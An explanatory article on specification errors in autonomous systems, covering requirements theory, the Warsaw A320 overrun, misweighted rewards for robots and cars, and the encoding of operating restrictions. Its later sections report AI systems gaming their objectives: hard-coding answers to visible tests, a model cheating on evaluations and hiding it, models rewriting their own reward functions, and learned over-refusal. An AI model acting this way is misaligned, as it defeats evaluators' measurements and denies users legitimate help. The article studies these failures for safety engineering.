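# Specification errors in autonomous systems: misstated goals and operating restrictions that were not encoded

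## What is a specification error in an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without a person controlling each one. Examples include driverless cars, air-defence batteries, some drones, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. People must tell such a system what to do and what not to do. A specification error is a gap between what they specified and what they intended, so that harm follows even when the hardware and code work and the system carries out the specification correctly.

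Specification errors are older than modern machine learning. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) contrasted them with the programming errors behind the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. He was interested in failures where the computer runs properly and the software satisfies its specification, but the results "may be disastrous" because the engineers misidentified what people needed, expressed it badly or reasoned from false assumptions about the system's surroundings.

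Jackson's running example, a lift, is simple enough to illustrate the terms used here. The *controller* is the part of a system, software or learned model, that chooses actions from what it senses. In the lift, it is the program that switches the motor. The *specification* is everything that tells the controller what to do and not do, including goals, rules, limits, thresholds and instructions. For a trip up to the third floor, it might be to set the motor to run upwards, switch it on, wait until the sensor at floor three trips, and switch it off. The *objective* is the goal in the form the controller uses, which here is "sensor three on, motor off" rather than the passenger's wish to step out on the third floor. In a trained system the objective may be a numerical reward, and in a weapon it may be a definition of a target. An *operating restriction* limits where, when, against what or under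 which conditions a system may act. For example, a lift must not move with its doors open. For automated vehicles, engineers call the permitted set of roads, speeds and weather the operational design domain. A *domain assumption* is a belief about the world that must be true for the specification to achieve its purpose, such as that the lift car coasts another eight inches after the motor stops.

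The meaning of "specification" varies between fields. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a description of what a system should do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses it for the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want. Jackson's sense is narrower than either, because he allows only conditions on events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings, such as the motor switch and the floor sensor.

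### How a specification meets a requirement

A requirement is what people want to be true in the world. The lift's passengers want the car to arrive at their floor, but the program touches only a switch and a sensor. Facts about motors, cables and shafts have to bridge the distance, and Jackson put the whole relation in one line (with E, for environment, where A stands here):

S, A ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means "entails". The requirement R follows from the specification S and the domain assumptions A, with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson developed this framework with Pamela Zave, who recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled such basic matters.

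In the lift example, each floor's sensor trips when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a car that loses power rises another 8 inches. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough to step out safely. Without the coasting distance, we could not deduce where the car will stop.

A specification error can occur because somebody wrote down the wrong requirement. One can then correctly deduce that the machine meets the requirement, yet it delivers something nobody wanted. For example, an owner who asks for the shortest average wait may get a lift that serves the top floor poorly. The average is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for good service, and optimizing hard for a proxy can produce results that don't meet the real aim.

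A specification error can also be a missing restriction. The system delivers the result people wanted, but nothing in it rules out crossing a limit they wanted it to respect. Often somebody knew about the limit. For example, a caretaker puts up a notice that the fifth floor is closed for repairs, but the lift keeps taking passengers there because nobody entered the closure in a form its program could apply.

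An assumption about the world can also be false. Suppose a nearly empty car coasts 11 inches instead of the assumed 8. It stops 2.75 inches above the floor, and people trip over the step. S and A still entail R, but A is false for this building.

A false assumption and a wrong requirement can be two descriptions of the same error. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. The software cannot detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when engine speed rises, on the assumption that this happens exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioner also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver does not intend to move. The engineers made a false assumption if the requirement was "release when the driver wants to start", but if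 it was "release when engine speed rises", they correctly met the wrong requirement. Which description applies depends on how closely the written requirement followed the driver's purpose.

Determining whether A is true requires knowledge of the domain, such as engines, hospitals or wet runways, and cannot be done by logic alone. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a study mapping the research literature, describes the validation of requirements as highly dependent on such knowledge.

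### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway. The aircraft had three ways to slow down: spoilers, which rise from the wings to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway; reverse thrust, which redirects the engines' push; and wheel brakes. Each depended on a condition used as a proxy for the aircraft being on the ground, and the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

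| Device | Condition for it to work | Delay after the first wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing-gear legs, or wheels on both legs turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots | Released at 9 seconds, fully raised at 11 |
| Reverse thrust | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs | Released at 9 seconds, full power at 14 |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning at over 80% of a computed reference speed | About 13 seconds |

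Air traffic control had told the pilots to expect a light headwind with some crosswind. They carried extra speed in case of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and landed with the right wing low to counter the crosswind, but by then they had a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway at a ground speed of 170 knots, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilots tried to use reverse thrust and wheel braking, but neither worked. The accident synopsis from RVS, a research group at the University of Bielefeld, also gives this delay as nine seconds. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an earth bank 90 metres further on. The training captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

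The table's middle column is S in the relation. The requirement R is that the spoilers and reversers must never deploy in the air, and must deploy when the aircraft is rolling on the runway and the crew call for them. The assumption A is that the signals are present when, and only when, the aircraft is on the ground. The signals were present only on the ground, as assumed, but for nine seconds at Warsaw the aircraft was on the ground without them.

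*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Clive Leyman, 1996) showed that an A320 could be on the runway without producing either of the signals its spoilers needed to deploy. Leyman had been responsible for the aircraft's landing gear at British Aerospace. Each shock absorber needed a load of about 6.3 tonnes to compress, so the pair needed 12.6. By Leyman's estimate, the wings were still supporting 49.5 tonnes at 149 knots, which left only 9.3 tonnes on all the wheels together. The load did not pass the threshold until the aircraft slowed to around 143 knots, so even a perfectly level landing at 149 knots would have waited about four seconds for its spoilers. The alternative signal, wheel rotation, also failed. In the actual landing, the left wheels were in the air for most of the delay, and Leyman concluded that the right wheels were aquaplaning, sliding on a film of water without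 spinning up.

Van Lamsweerde suggests that the accident may have come from a single wrong belief, that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. That belief explains only part of the logic, because the reversers did not depend on wheel rotation.

Waiting for weight on both legs is a reasonable precaution, because spoilers that open in flight can make an aircraft drop out of the air, and braking on one side only can swing it off the edge of the runway. The pilots could also still have taken off again for another attempt. These points explain why the designers cared about the half of the requirement that they met, but the design still did not meet the other half. The logic was also not easy for pilots to understand. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, restated the flight manual's description of the braking system in formal diagrams and found ambiguities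 and omissions.

### A test for specification errors

A failure is a specification error if the harm would still have occurred had every part done exactly what it was specified to do.

A lift can stop between floors because of a specification error or because of some other fault. If the floor sensor stuck, the cause is a component failure, since a sensor that met its specification would have tripped. If a programmer typed the wrong sensor number, the cause is a coding bug, and if a technician skipped a step in the maintenance procedure, it is an operator error. The cause is a specification error if the sensor tripped, the program cut the motor and the technician followed the procedure, but the car still overshot because nobody had allowed for light loads.

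A trained controller, unlike a lift program, can learn a different goal from the one its designers specified. For example, designers might reward a delivery robot for reaching a green door that stands at the end of the corridor in every training building. The robot may learn to go to the ends of corridors instead, and then it will go to the wrong place in a building with a different layout. This is a failure of learning and not a specification error, because the reward specified the right goal. The distinction is slightly blurred because the training buildings were also part of how the designers told the robot what to do, and in those buildings reaching the green door was the same as reaching the end of the corridor.

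Safety engineers already make a similar distinction. Sogokon and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns hazards from hardware and software failures, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a vehicle's decisions are sound when nothing has malfunctioned. Specification errors in a vehicle's decisions are a nominal-safety problem. ISO 26262, the international functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards from malfunction, so a manufacturer could meet it in full and still ship a car with a specification error.

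The test is harder to apply to Warsaw than it first appears. For the machine alone, the answer is yes. The aircraft was serviceable, and the logic released each device when its condition was met. Leyman calculated that a different trigger, one main leg plus the nose wheel, as on the later A330 and A340, would have cut the landing distance to 2,510 metres, with 2,830 available. That figure seems to also assume no aquaplaning, because the same analysis gives 2,745 metres when only the trigger changes. The aircraft would have stayed on the runway in either case, but with only 85 metres to spare in the second.

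The pilots also had a specification. The flight manual limited the tailwind on landing to 10 knots, and they landed with considerably more. Leyman estimated that if they had stayed within the airline's limits for wind and speed, and landed level, both shock absorbers would have compressed promptly and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. If the crew counts as part of the system, then not every part met its specification.

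The answer depends on whose conduct the question covers, so it is best to ask about the machine first and the people afterwards. Here the answer is yes for the machine and no for the people, which means that the specification error was real but somebody had to exceed a limit to expose it. How to divide the blame is a separate dispute, and Leyman thought it was not useful to isolate a single cause. Leyman had heard informally that both companies responded, Lufthansa by recommending less flap in extreme weather and Airbus by adding logic to shed some lift immediately on touchdown.

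The test works only if every part has a specification. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian and then, one almost identical video frame later, give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. We can't say whether the classifier malfunctioned unless someone specified how stable its output had to be.

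### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between a system's intended function and its specified function. Intentions are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the explicit specification from which engineers build. Some gap exists in any complex system, and a specification error is a case in which the gap can do harm. Burton and colleagues argue that autonomy makes the gap harder to close because the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe fully, the systems themselves are hard to predict, and machines take over decisions that people used to make.

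Transferring decisions from people to machines matters because people fill in gaps in their instructions as they go. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells a driver who is overtaking to return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule to show why rules written for people do not work as specifications for machines. A learner driver finds out during lessons what counts as cutting in, but a controller must be given a definition it can compute, and whoever supplies that definition has to guess what other drivers might do. If the guess is wrong, the safety argument based on it is in doubt.

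When a system learns from data, nobody has to write the rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that somebody still has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. One of their cases is the AI Clinician, a system that advises on treating sepsis. Its developers built it largely with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn a numerical reward. It uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The intention is to treat and cure the patient. The specification is to take actions that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states, and it covers only what staff have entered in the electronic record, which leaves out some fluid losses. The system might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor at the bedside could see already had too much.

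For now, engineers mostly narrow the gap by limiting what the system does. They confine a driverless car to mapped districts, forbid it to overtake, or leave the final decision on a drug to a doctor. These are operating restrictions, and each works only if the controller, or a person monitoring it, can detect when the system has reached the limit.

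## How does a wrongly stated goal lead to a harmful decision?

A controller can obey every operating restriction and still cause harm if its goal is wrong. This is easiest to see in a controller that lists its available actions, predicts the result of each, scores each prediction and takes the action with the highest score. A route planner works this way at every junction. In reinforcement learning, most of the scoring happens during training, and the trained controller tends towards high-scoring actions without necessarily calculating a score when it acts.

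When a controller compares two actions, it ignores any difference that its score leaves out, even one that people care about. The smallest advantage on anything the score does count then determines the choice. For example, a delivery robot whose score counts only time will squeeze past a toddler to save one second, because the score does not include the risk to the child.

### When the two evaluations pick different actions

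The true evaluation of an action a, written U(a), is how good its consequences are, on average, by the standards of the people it affects. The specified evaluation, Û(a), is the score the controller uses. People want the action with the highest U, but the controller takes the one with the highest Û.

A stated goal Û can score every action differently from the intended goal U without causing harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis of AI risk, gives the case where Û = cU + d, with c positive and both constants the same for every action. The ranking of actions is then unchanged, so a system that doubles every score or adds ten points to each still chooses the right action.

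Trouble comes from an error that varies between actions. Call the error e(a) = Û(a) − U(a), and suppose that action b is truly better than action a. The controller will choose a over b anyway whenever

e(a) − e(b) > U(b) − U(a)

In words, the score overrates a, relative to b, by more than b's real advantage.

The same inequality limits the loss. If the error never exceeds ε in either direction, the left side is at most 2ε, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Sienicki and Sienicki also derive this bound, and stress that it requires the error to be small for every available action. Engineers can measure the error only on actions they have tried. A controller that searches widely will reach untried actions, and because it selects for a high Û, it will tend to choose those that the score overrates.

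### A delivery robot with a small collision penalty

Suppose a robot can carry parcels across a campus by two routes. The path around the edge takes 10 minutes and has a negligible chance of a collision with a person. The shortcut through a crowded courtyard takes 6 minutes and has a probability p of a collision. The designers subtract 1 point from the robot's score for each minute and 20 points for a collision, and a collision does not end the trip.

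Û(path) = −10

Û(shortcut) = −6 − 20p

The shortcut scores higher when −6 − 20p > −10, so the robot will cut through the courtyard whenever the collision probability p is below 0.2, or one trip in five. If the real probability is 2%, the shortcut scores −6.4 and the robot takes it every time. Over 1,000 deliveries, it saves about 67 hours and hits someone about 20 times.

With a penalty of c points, the threshold is the four minutes saved divided by c.

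| Collision penalty | Shortcut wins if p is below | Shortcut's score at p = 2% | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | −6.4 | Shortcut |
| 100 | 4% | −8 | Shortcut |
| 400 | 1% | −14 | Path |
| 400,000 | 0.001% | −8,006 | Path |

Raising the penalty from 20 to 100 does not change what the robot does. At 400 it behaves well, and a designer adjusting the number by watching the robot would probably stop there. But a penalty of 400 still equates one collision with 400 minutes. If roadworks stretch the path to 30 minutes, the path scores −30, the shortcut still scores −14, and the robot starts using the courtyard again.

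Suppose people would accept a four-minute saving only if the risk were below 1 in 100,000. The right penalty is then 400,000, which keeps the robot on the path with or without the roadworks. With that penalty, the path scores 7,996 points more than the shortcut. The original penalty of 20 scored the shortcut 7,999.6 points too high, which put it 3.6 points ahead of the path. Forbidding the courtyard as a hard constraint would avoid the need to choose a penalty, but it has other difficulties.

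### Weights, missing terms, measures and horizons

The robot's score had a *wrong weight*: it counted the right things but gave them the wrong relative importance. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from current models, which learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests when rewards were lopsided. A wrong weight can be fixed by changing the number, provided somebody knows the correct value.

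Changing the weights in a robot's score will not fix a missing term. If the score has no term for blocking wheelchair ramps, the robot will park on them whenever that saves time, however large the collision penalty is.

A *wrong measure* is an entry that addresses the right concern but measures it by the wrong quantity. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes an example in a traffic simulator, where a trained controller drove a car that had to merge onto a highway. The researchers wanted short average journey times but rewarded high average speed. Controllers with small neural networks merged, slowing the other cars a little, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average journey time also rose because the car on the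 ramp was stuck. Giving speed more weight in the reward would only have strengthened the incentive to stop the car.

Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys in ordinary traffic. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies to the merging example because fast traffic and short journeys go together only while every driver is trying to get somewhere, and the controller found a situation in which one driver was not. A proxy can also fail because selecting for high scores favours measurement errors, or because people change their behaviour to suit it. Past correlation between a proxy and the true goal is only weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues built, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, but trained controllers still exploited the difference between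 them.

A *wrong time horizon* means scoring stops too early. If the designers score each trip separately, the robot may bounce down kerbs and wear out its wheels within a month. The rule for ending a trip can also be wrong. If a collision ended the trip and deducted only 3 points, driving into a wall after one minute would score −4, which is higher than the score for either route.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on small grid puzzles. In one, set on an island, the model lost a point for each step, and entering the water ended the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water, since a short episode lost fewer points than a long one spent wandering. They seem to have mistaken water for the goal, because both ended the episode. Reaching the goal would have scored higher still, so this was mainly a failure of learning,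 but the scoring did favor entering the water early over searching without success.

Pan and colleagues put limits on when a goal is measured in the same class as limits on where it is measured, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets. They count missing terms as wrong measures. Separating the two is still useful, because a designer fixes a missing term by adding it and a wrong measure by replacing it.

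### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimizing a score will substantially change the things it omits, even though a designer might hope they would stay roughly the same.

In this model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and more of each is always better. A constraint ties them together, so that once resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. The designer builds the score from only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the score as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the score by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on one that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

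One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the sum of the squares of the four values cannot exceed 100. The system's score includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until it reaches its maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. Anyone who judged the project at that point would call it a success. But the system's score, which counts only revenue and engagement, is 10 there and can go higher, so the system continues until those two stand at about 7.07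 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

The loss in this version is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved when the loss can grow without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

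These results rest on the strong assumptions that the objective stays fixed, the robot fully maximizes it, and everything people value competes for the same resources. The last assumption is often false. For example, a robot scored only on how quickly it delivers hot meals will also deliver them warm, even though temperature is not in the score. The conclusion also changes if the robot cannot affect the omitted attributes, because then any gain in a suitably built score is a real gain. It changes again if people keep revising the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that revision guarantees improvement, up to a point, if each version covers what people currently care about most, the robot wastes nothing, and the world changes slowly compared with the revisions. A controller that treats its stated goal as uncertain also relaxes the assumption of a fixed objective.

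Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe. They propose a narrower test, which is to list the courses of action that would be acceptable by people's real standards and check whether any course that maximises the score falls outside the list. If one does, the specification has a possible defect. Harm still need not follow, because the controller may choose an acceptable course with the same score, lack permission to act, or have learned to do something other than maximise its score. This is a fair correction to the habit of treating every gap as a danger, since every specification has gaps. But the test is hard to apply, because someone has to know which actions maximise the score in conditions that nobody has tried yet.

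*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to specify for a highly capable system to be safe when its objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes. The main theorem is that such an objective must carry at least D/q bits of information about what people want, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and q is the highest of these averages. The bound depends on q because the designer cannot know in advance which safe outcomes will be reachable, and so has to specify enough of them to cover the possibilities. If D were 10 bits and q one in a million, the designer would need at least 10 million bits.

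The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences clearly violate this assumption because they are full of patterns. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the burden remains prohibitive, but they leave richer kinds of generalisation to future work. They also acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting a bad objective have been benign, and that designers can usually patch an objective once they see the problem.

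### Driving rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied much the same arithmetic as in the delivery example to published work. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and picked ten to reconstruct in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, since only one of the ten papers had described its set-up thoroughly. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the reward a particular trip would receive.

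The first comparison was between two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score, though presumably everyone involved would prefer the parked car.

They then asked how often each function would tolerate a crash. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the probability of arriving safely. The function is indifferent between setting out and staying parked when

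G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a 1 km trip earns 100 points on arrival, a crash halfway loses 900, and staying parked earns nothing. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when the probability of a safe trip, p, is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. Counting the half-trip that ends in the crash, this function would score driving above staying parked for any car that averaged more than 9.5 km between collisions.

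Knox and colleagues compared the nine published functions with American crash statistics. Even the strictest would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

The comparison is rough. The figure for drunk teenagers is the ordinary teenage rate multiplied by 37, and one of the nine functions was written for a racing video game. The calculation gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones, though nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training. A car trained on a reward with a low standard also may not have driven that badly. But the difference, a factor of 2,000, is far too large for these problems to explain.

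A small penalty is useful early in training, when a car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But all eight teams that described their process had simply adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. This kind of tuning could give the delivery robot a penalty of 400, which works on the test route but fails when the roadworks start.

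Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common design in which researchers still set the collision penalty by hand, and notes that no safety standard, including ISO 26262, defines safety in a form that a reward function could use. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric, related to the parked-car test, for how closely a reward function's ranking of possible behaviours matches a person's. The quality of the metric is limited by the quality of the preferences that the person supplies.

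*CaRL* (2025) replaces the usual reward, a sum of many terms, with a single term, the share of the route completed. Breaking a rule either ends the episode or reduces the reward by a multiplier. In simulation, the trained system far outperformed other reinforcement learning methods with more complicated rewards. With fewer terms, designers have fewer weights to get wrong, but the reward may still favor crashing over staying parked. This happens if the car keeps its credit for the distance covered before the crash and the designers add no further penalty.

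*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adds a risk term to the reward, so that the car loses points for getting dangerously close to obstacles and other vehicles before it hits anything. Knox and colleagues had warned against rewards that describe how to drive well instead of measuring the result. For example, a reward for keeping to the centre of the track had kept one car from taking the best line. But designers have reason to use such rewards despite that risk, because collisions are rare and come late, and a system that relies on them as a signal learns slowly.

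### Does stronger optimisation widen the gap?

Researchers say a system is *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when it earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Knox and colleagues object that both terms unfairly blame the system for correctly optimising a flawed reward function. It matters a great deal whether the problem shrinks or grows as systems improve.

Pan and colleagues trained controllers of different sizes on nine misstated rewards, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. More capable controllers often earned more of the specified reward and less of the true one. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped suddenly at some size, and the results from smaller controllers gave little warning. The other four cases were harmless. In the video game, for instance, larger controllers rewarded for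 surviving while shooting as little as possible also achieved higher game scores, because they survived longer.

Theory suggests that optimising a proxy for the true goal usually improves results at first, but that optimising it further makes them worse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that when a proxy is used to select a language model's outputs, true performance first improves and later declines. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, called Goldilocks' law, that under mild conditions even a proxy with very little information about people's wishes can beat an uninformed policy, provided that it is optimised weakly enough. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping the trained model close to the starting model or by stopping training early.

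Çağatan and Zhao measured how training affects language models. In one of their puzzles, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present. A hidden score, which represents the true standard, counts the shortcut as a violation either way. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, with no gap between them. Training opened a gap: a model with 7 billion parameters reached about 25 on the visible score and 10 on the hidden one in two of three runs. A model twice that size reached about 40 and 25, so it did better than the smaller model on the hidden score too.

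In another puzzle, the models were supposed to drive a boat around a circuit but learned to step back and forth over a single reward tile. They scored about 22 on the visible measure and close to zero on the hidden one. Completing laps would have earned roughly 50 on both. This is poor evidence that strong optimisation is dangerous, because a stronger optimiser would have learned to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a failure to explore, in which the models settled on the first behaviour that earned a reward.

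*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, on the larger task of building 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that used the same features in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the program. Among the worst runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Not all of the gap comes from agents exploiting the visible tests, since an agent that fails to make its features work together would also produce one.

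Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. The gaps probably shrank because more capable language models are better at working out what the specification meant. But searching longer against the same tests optimizes for those tests without improving a model's understanding, and in *SpecBench* it did not remove the gap and sometimes widened it. The small networks in the traffic simulator could not work out what the designers meant, so extra capability only made them better at pursuing the goal as stated.

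Better understanding does not guarantee that a system will do what was intended either. METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when it was released in 2026, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited flaws in the test set-up, extracted hidden solutions, and tried to hide what it had done. The cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR's estimate of the length of task it could handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

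Telling a model what the task's designer intended may do little to stop it from exploiting a misstated goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the non-profit research institute MIRI, describes a test in which a model exploited the scoring in 80% of runs, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. The overview also describes a milder case at OpenAI, where a reward model, a network trained to score outputs, gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, which mentioned them excessively.

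It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that models can plainly behave this way, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. In one experiment it reviews, language models trained on a sequence of tasks designed to be exploitable went from exploiting easy tasks to rewriting their own reward functions, but in fewer than 1% of trials.

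## How do operating restrictions fail to reach the controller?

A limit that people have set may never reach the controller, as when the lift's program was never given the closure of the fifth floor. Suppose a city closes the street outside a primary school to vehicles from 8:15 to 9:00 on school days, and a company runs driverless delivery vans nearby. The vans' goal of delivering parcels quickly is sound, but they will stay out of the street only if somebody programs them to check their location and the time against the closure.

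Several people usually stand between the person who sets a limit and the person who programs it. *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Hartzog and Smart, 2017) describes a chain of three roles. End-users know the work, developers know the sensors and algorithms, and procurers turn the users' needs into a design that developers can build. End-users and developers do not deal with each other directly in this scheme, so a restriction set by an end-user reaches the developer only through the procurer.

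### From the person who sets a limit to the machine

A restriction may go unwritten because people follow it without thinking. Grimm and colleagues work through the design of a security robot that patrols a factory, approaches anyone it detects, asks for a pass, and raises the alarm if the pass is not valid. Nobody would need to tell a human guard not to keep asking a worker who has shown a valid pass, but under these instructions the robot detects the same worker after the check and asks again, indefinitely. The procurer has to add a new action, tracking, so that the robot can recognise someone it has already checked.

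Other limits come from the developers, who know what their equipment cannot do. The robot detects obstacles with a laser at knee height, which can miss tall, thin objects and works badly in bright daylight. The developer can warn the procurer, who then keeps the robot out of sunlit areas, or can add a check that flags when the light is too bright for the laser. With only the warning, the limit exists only in a manual and works only while people read, remember and follow it. If they don't, the robot will patrol a sunlit hall as it would any other. Grimm and colleagues call it a *warning failure* when users never properly learn of such a problem.

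A manufacturer can also build the limit into the machine. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) gives the example of the moped. In 1977, the UK added a maximum design speed of 30 mph to its legal definition of a moped and required manufacturers to fit a governor to enforce it. A rider cannot forget or ignore this limit. It was also easy to build because a governor only has to respond to speed, while the vans need a position, a clock and the school calendar.

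A programmer who does encode a limit may make it too broad or too narrow. If the programmer draws the closed area as a rectangle that includes the main road behind the school, the vans cannot reach half their customers. If the rectangle leaves out the lane to the side entrance, the vans will drive down it among the children. The lock on the spoilers at Warsaw was too broad, since it also kept them shut on the runway.

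An encoded rule sometimes differs from the written one on purpose. In baseball's rules, the strike zone is a space above home plate whose height depends on the batter's shoulders, waist and knees. Major League Baseball's automated system instead uses a flat rectangle across the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom at fixed percentages of the batter's height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement. If the people in charge of a rule knowingly choose the difference, the controller is doing what they intend, and there is no specification error.

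Even a well-encoded restriction may depend on a signal that arrives too late. Suppose a driverless car must slow down when visibility falls below 100 metres, and its software averages the sensor readings over 30 seconds to avoid false alarms. At 25 metres per second, the car can travel 750 metres into fog before the rule takes effect. A limit on flooded roads that depends on weather alerts can also fail, because the water may rise before the alert arrives. Designers have to add up every delay, including the time the vehicle needs to respond, and compare the total with how quickly the danger can develop.

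The data may also never be loaded. A company can have an accurate map of a street closure on its server while one van, parked out of radio range overnight, starts work with last week's map. The rule in the van's software is correct, but its list of closed streets is empty. In 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf lacked one set of the codes that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. These cases are easy to miss in testing because the test vehicle usually has its data.

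The van can have the right data in time and still enter the closed street if its designers encoded the closure as a penalty and the time saved outweighs it.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

Researchers have studied one of these losses, encoding errors, by experiment. A speed limit looks like the easiest restriction to encode, since checking it means comparing two numbers. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a study in which 52 programmers independently automated the enforcement of speed limits.

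The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Working alone, each had two weeks to write a program that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. They all received the same speed data, recorded by the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and realistic speed limits for the route. The recording covered an hour-long commute, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

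The results ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. All of them were for the same driver on the same journey, and neither the speeds nor the limits were in doubt.

The difference came from decisions the law had left open. The programmers had to choose how far over the limit a car could go before it counted as an offence, and whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, five minutes of continuous speeding is either one ticket or 300. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) notes that police officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph before they consider a ticket. Officers also never see a continuous record of someone's speed, so nobody had needed to decide how to count the offences in one.

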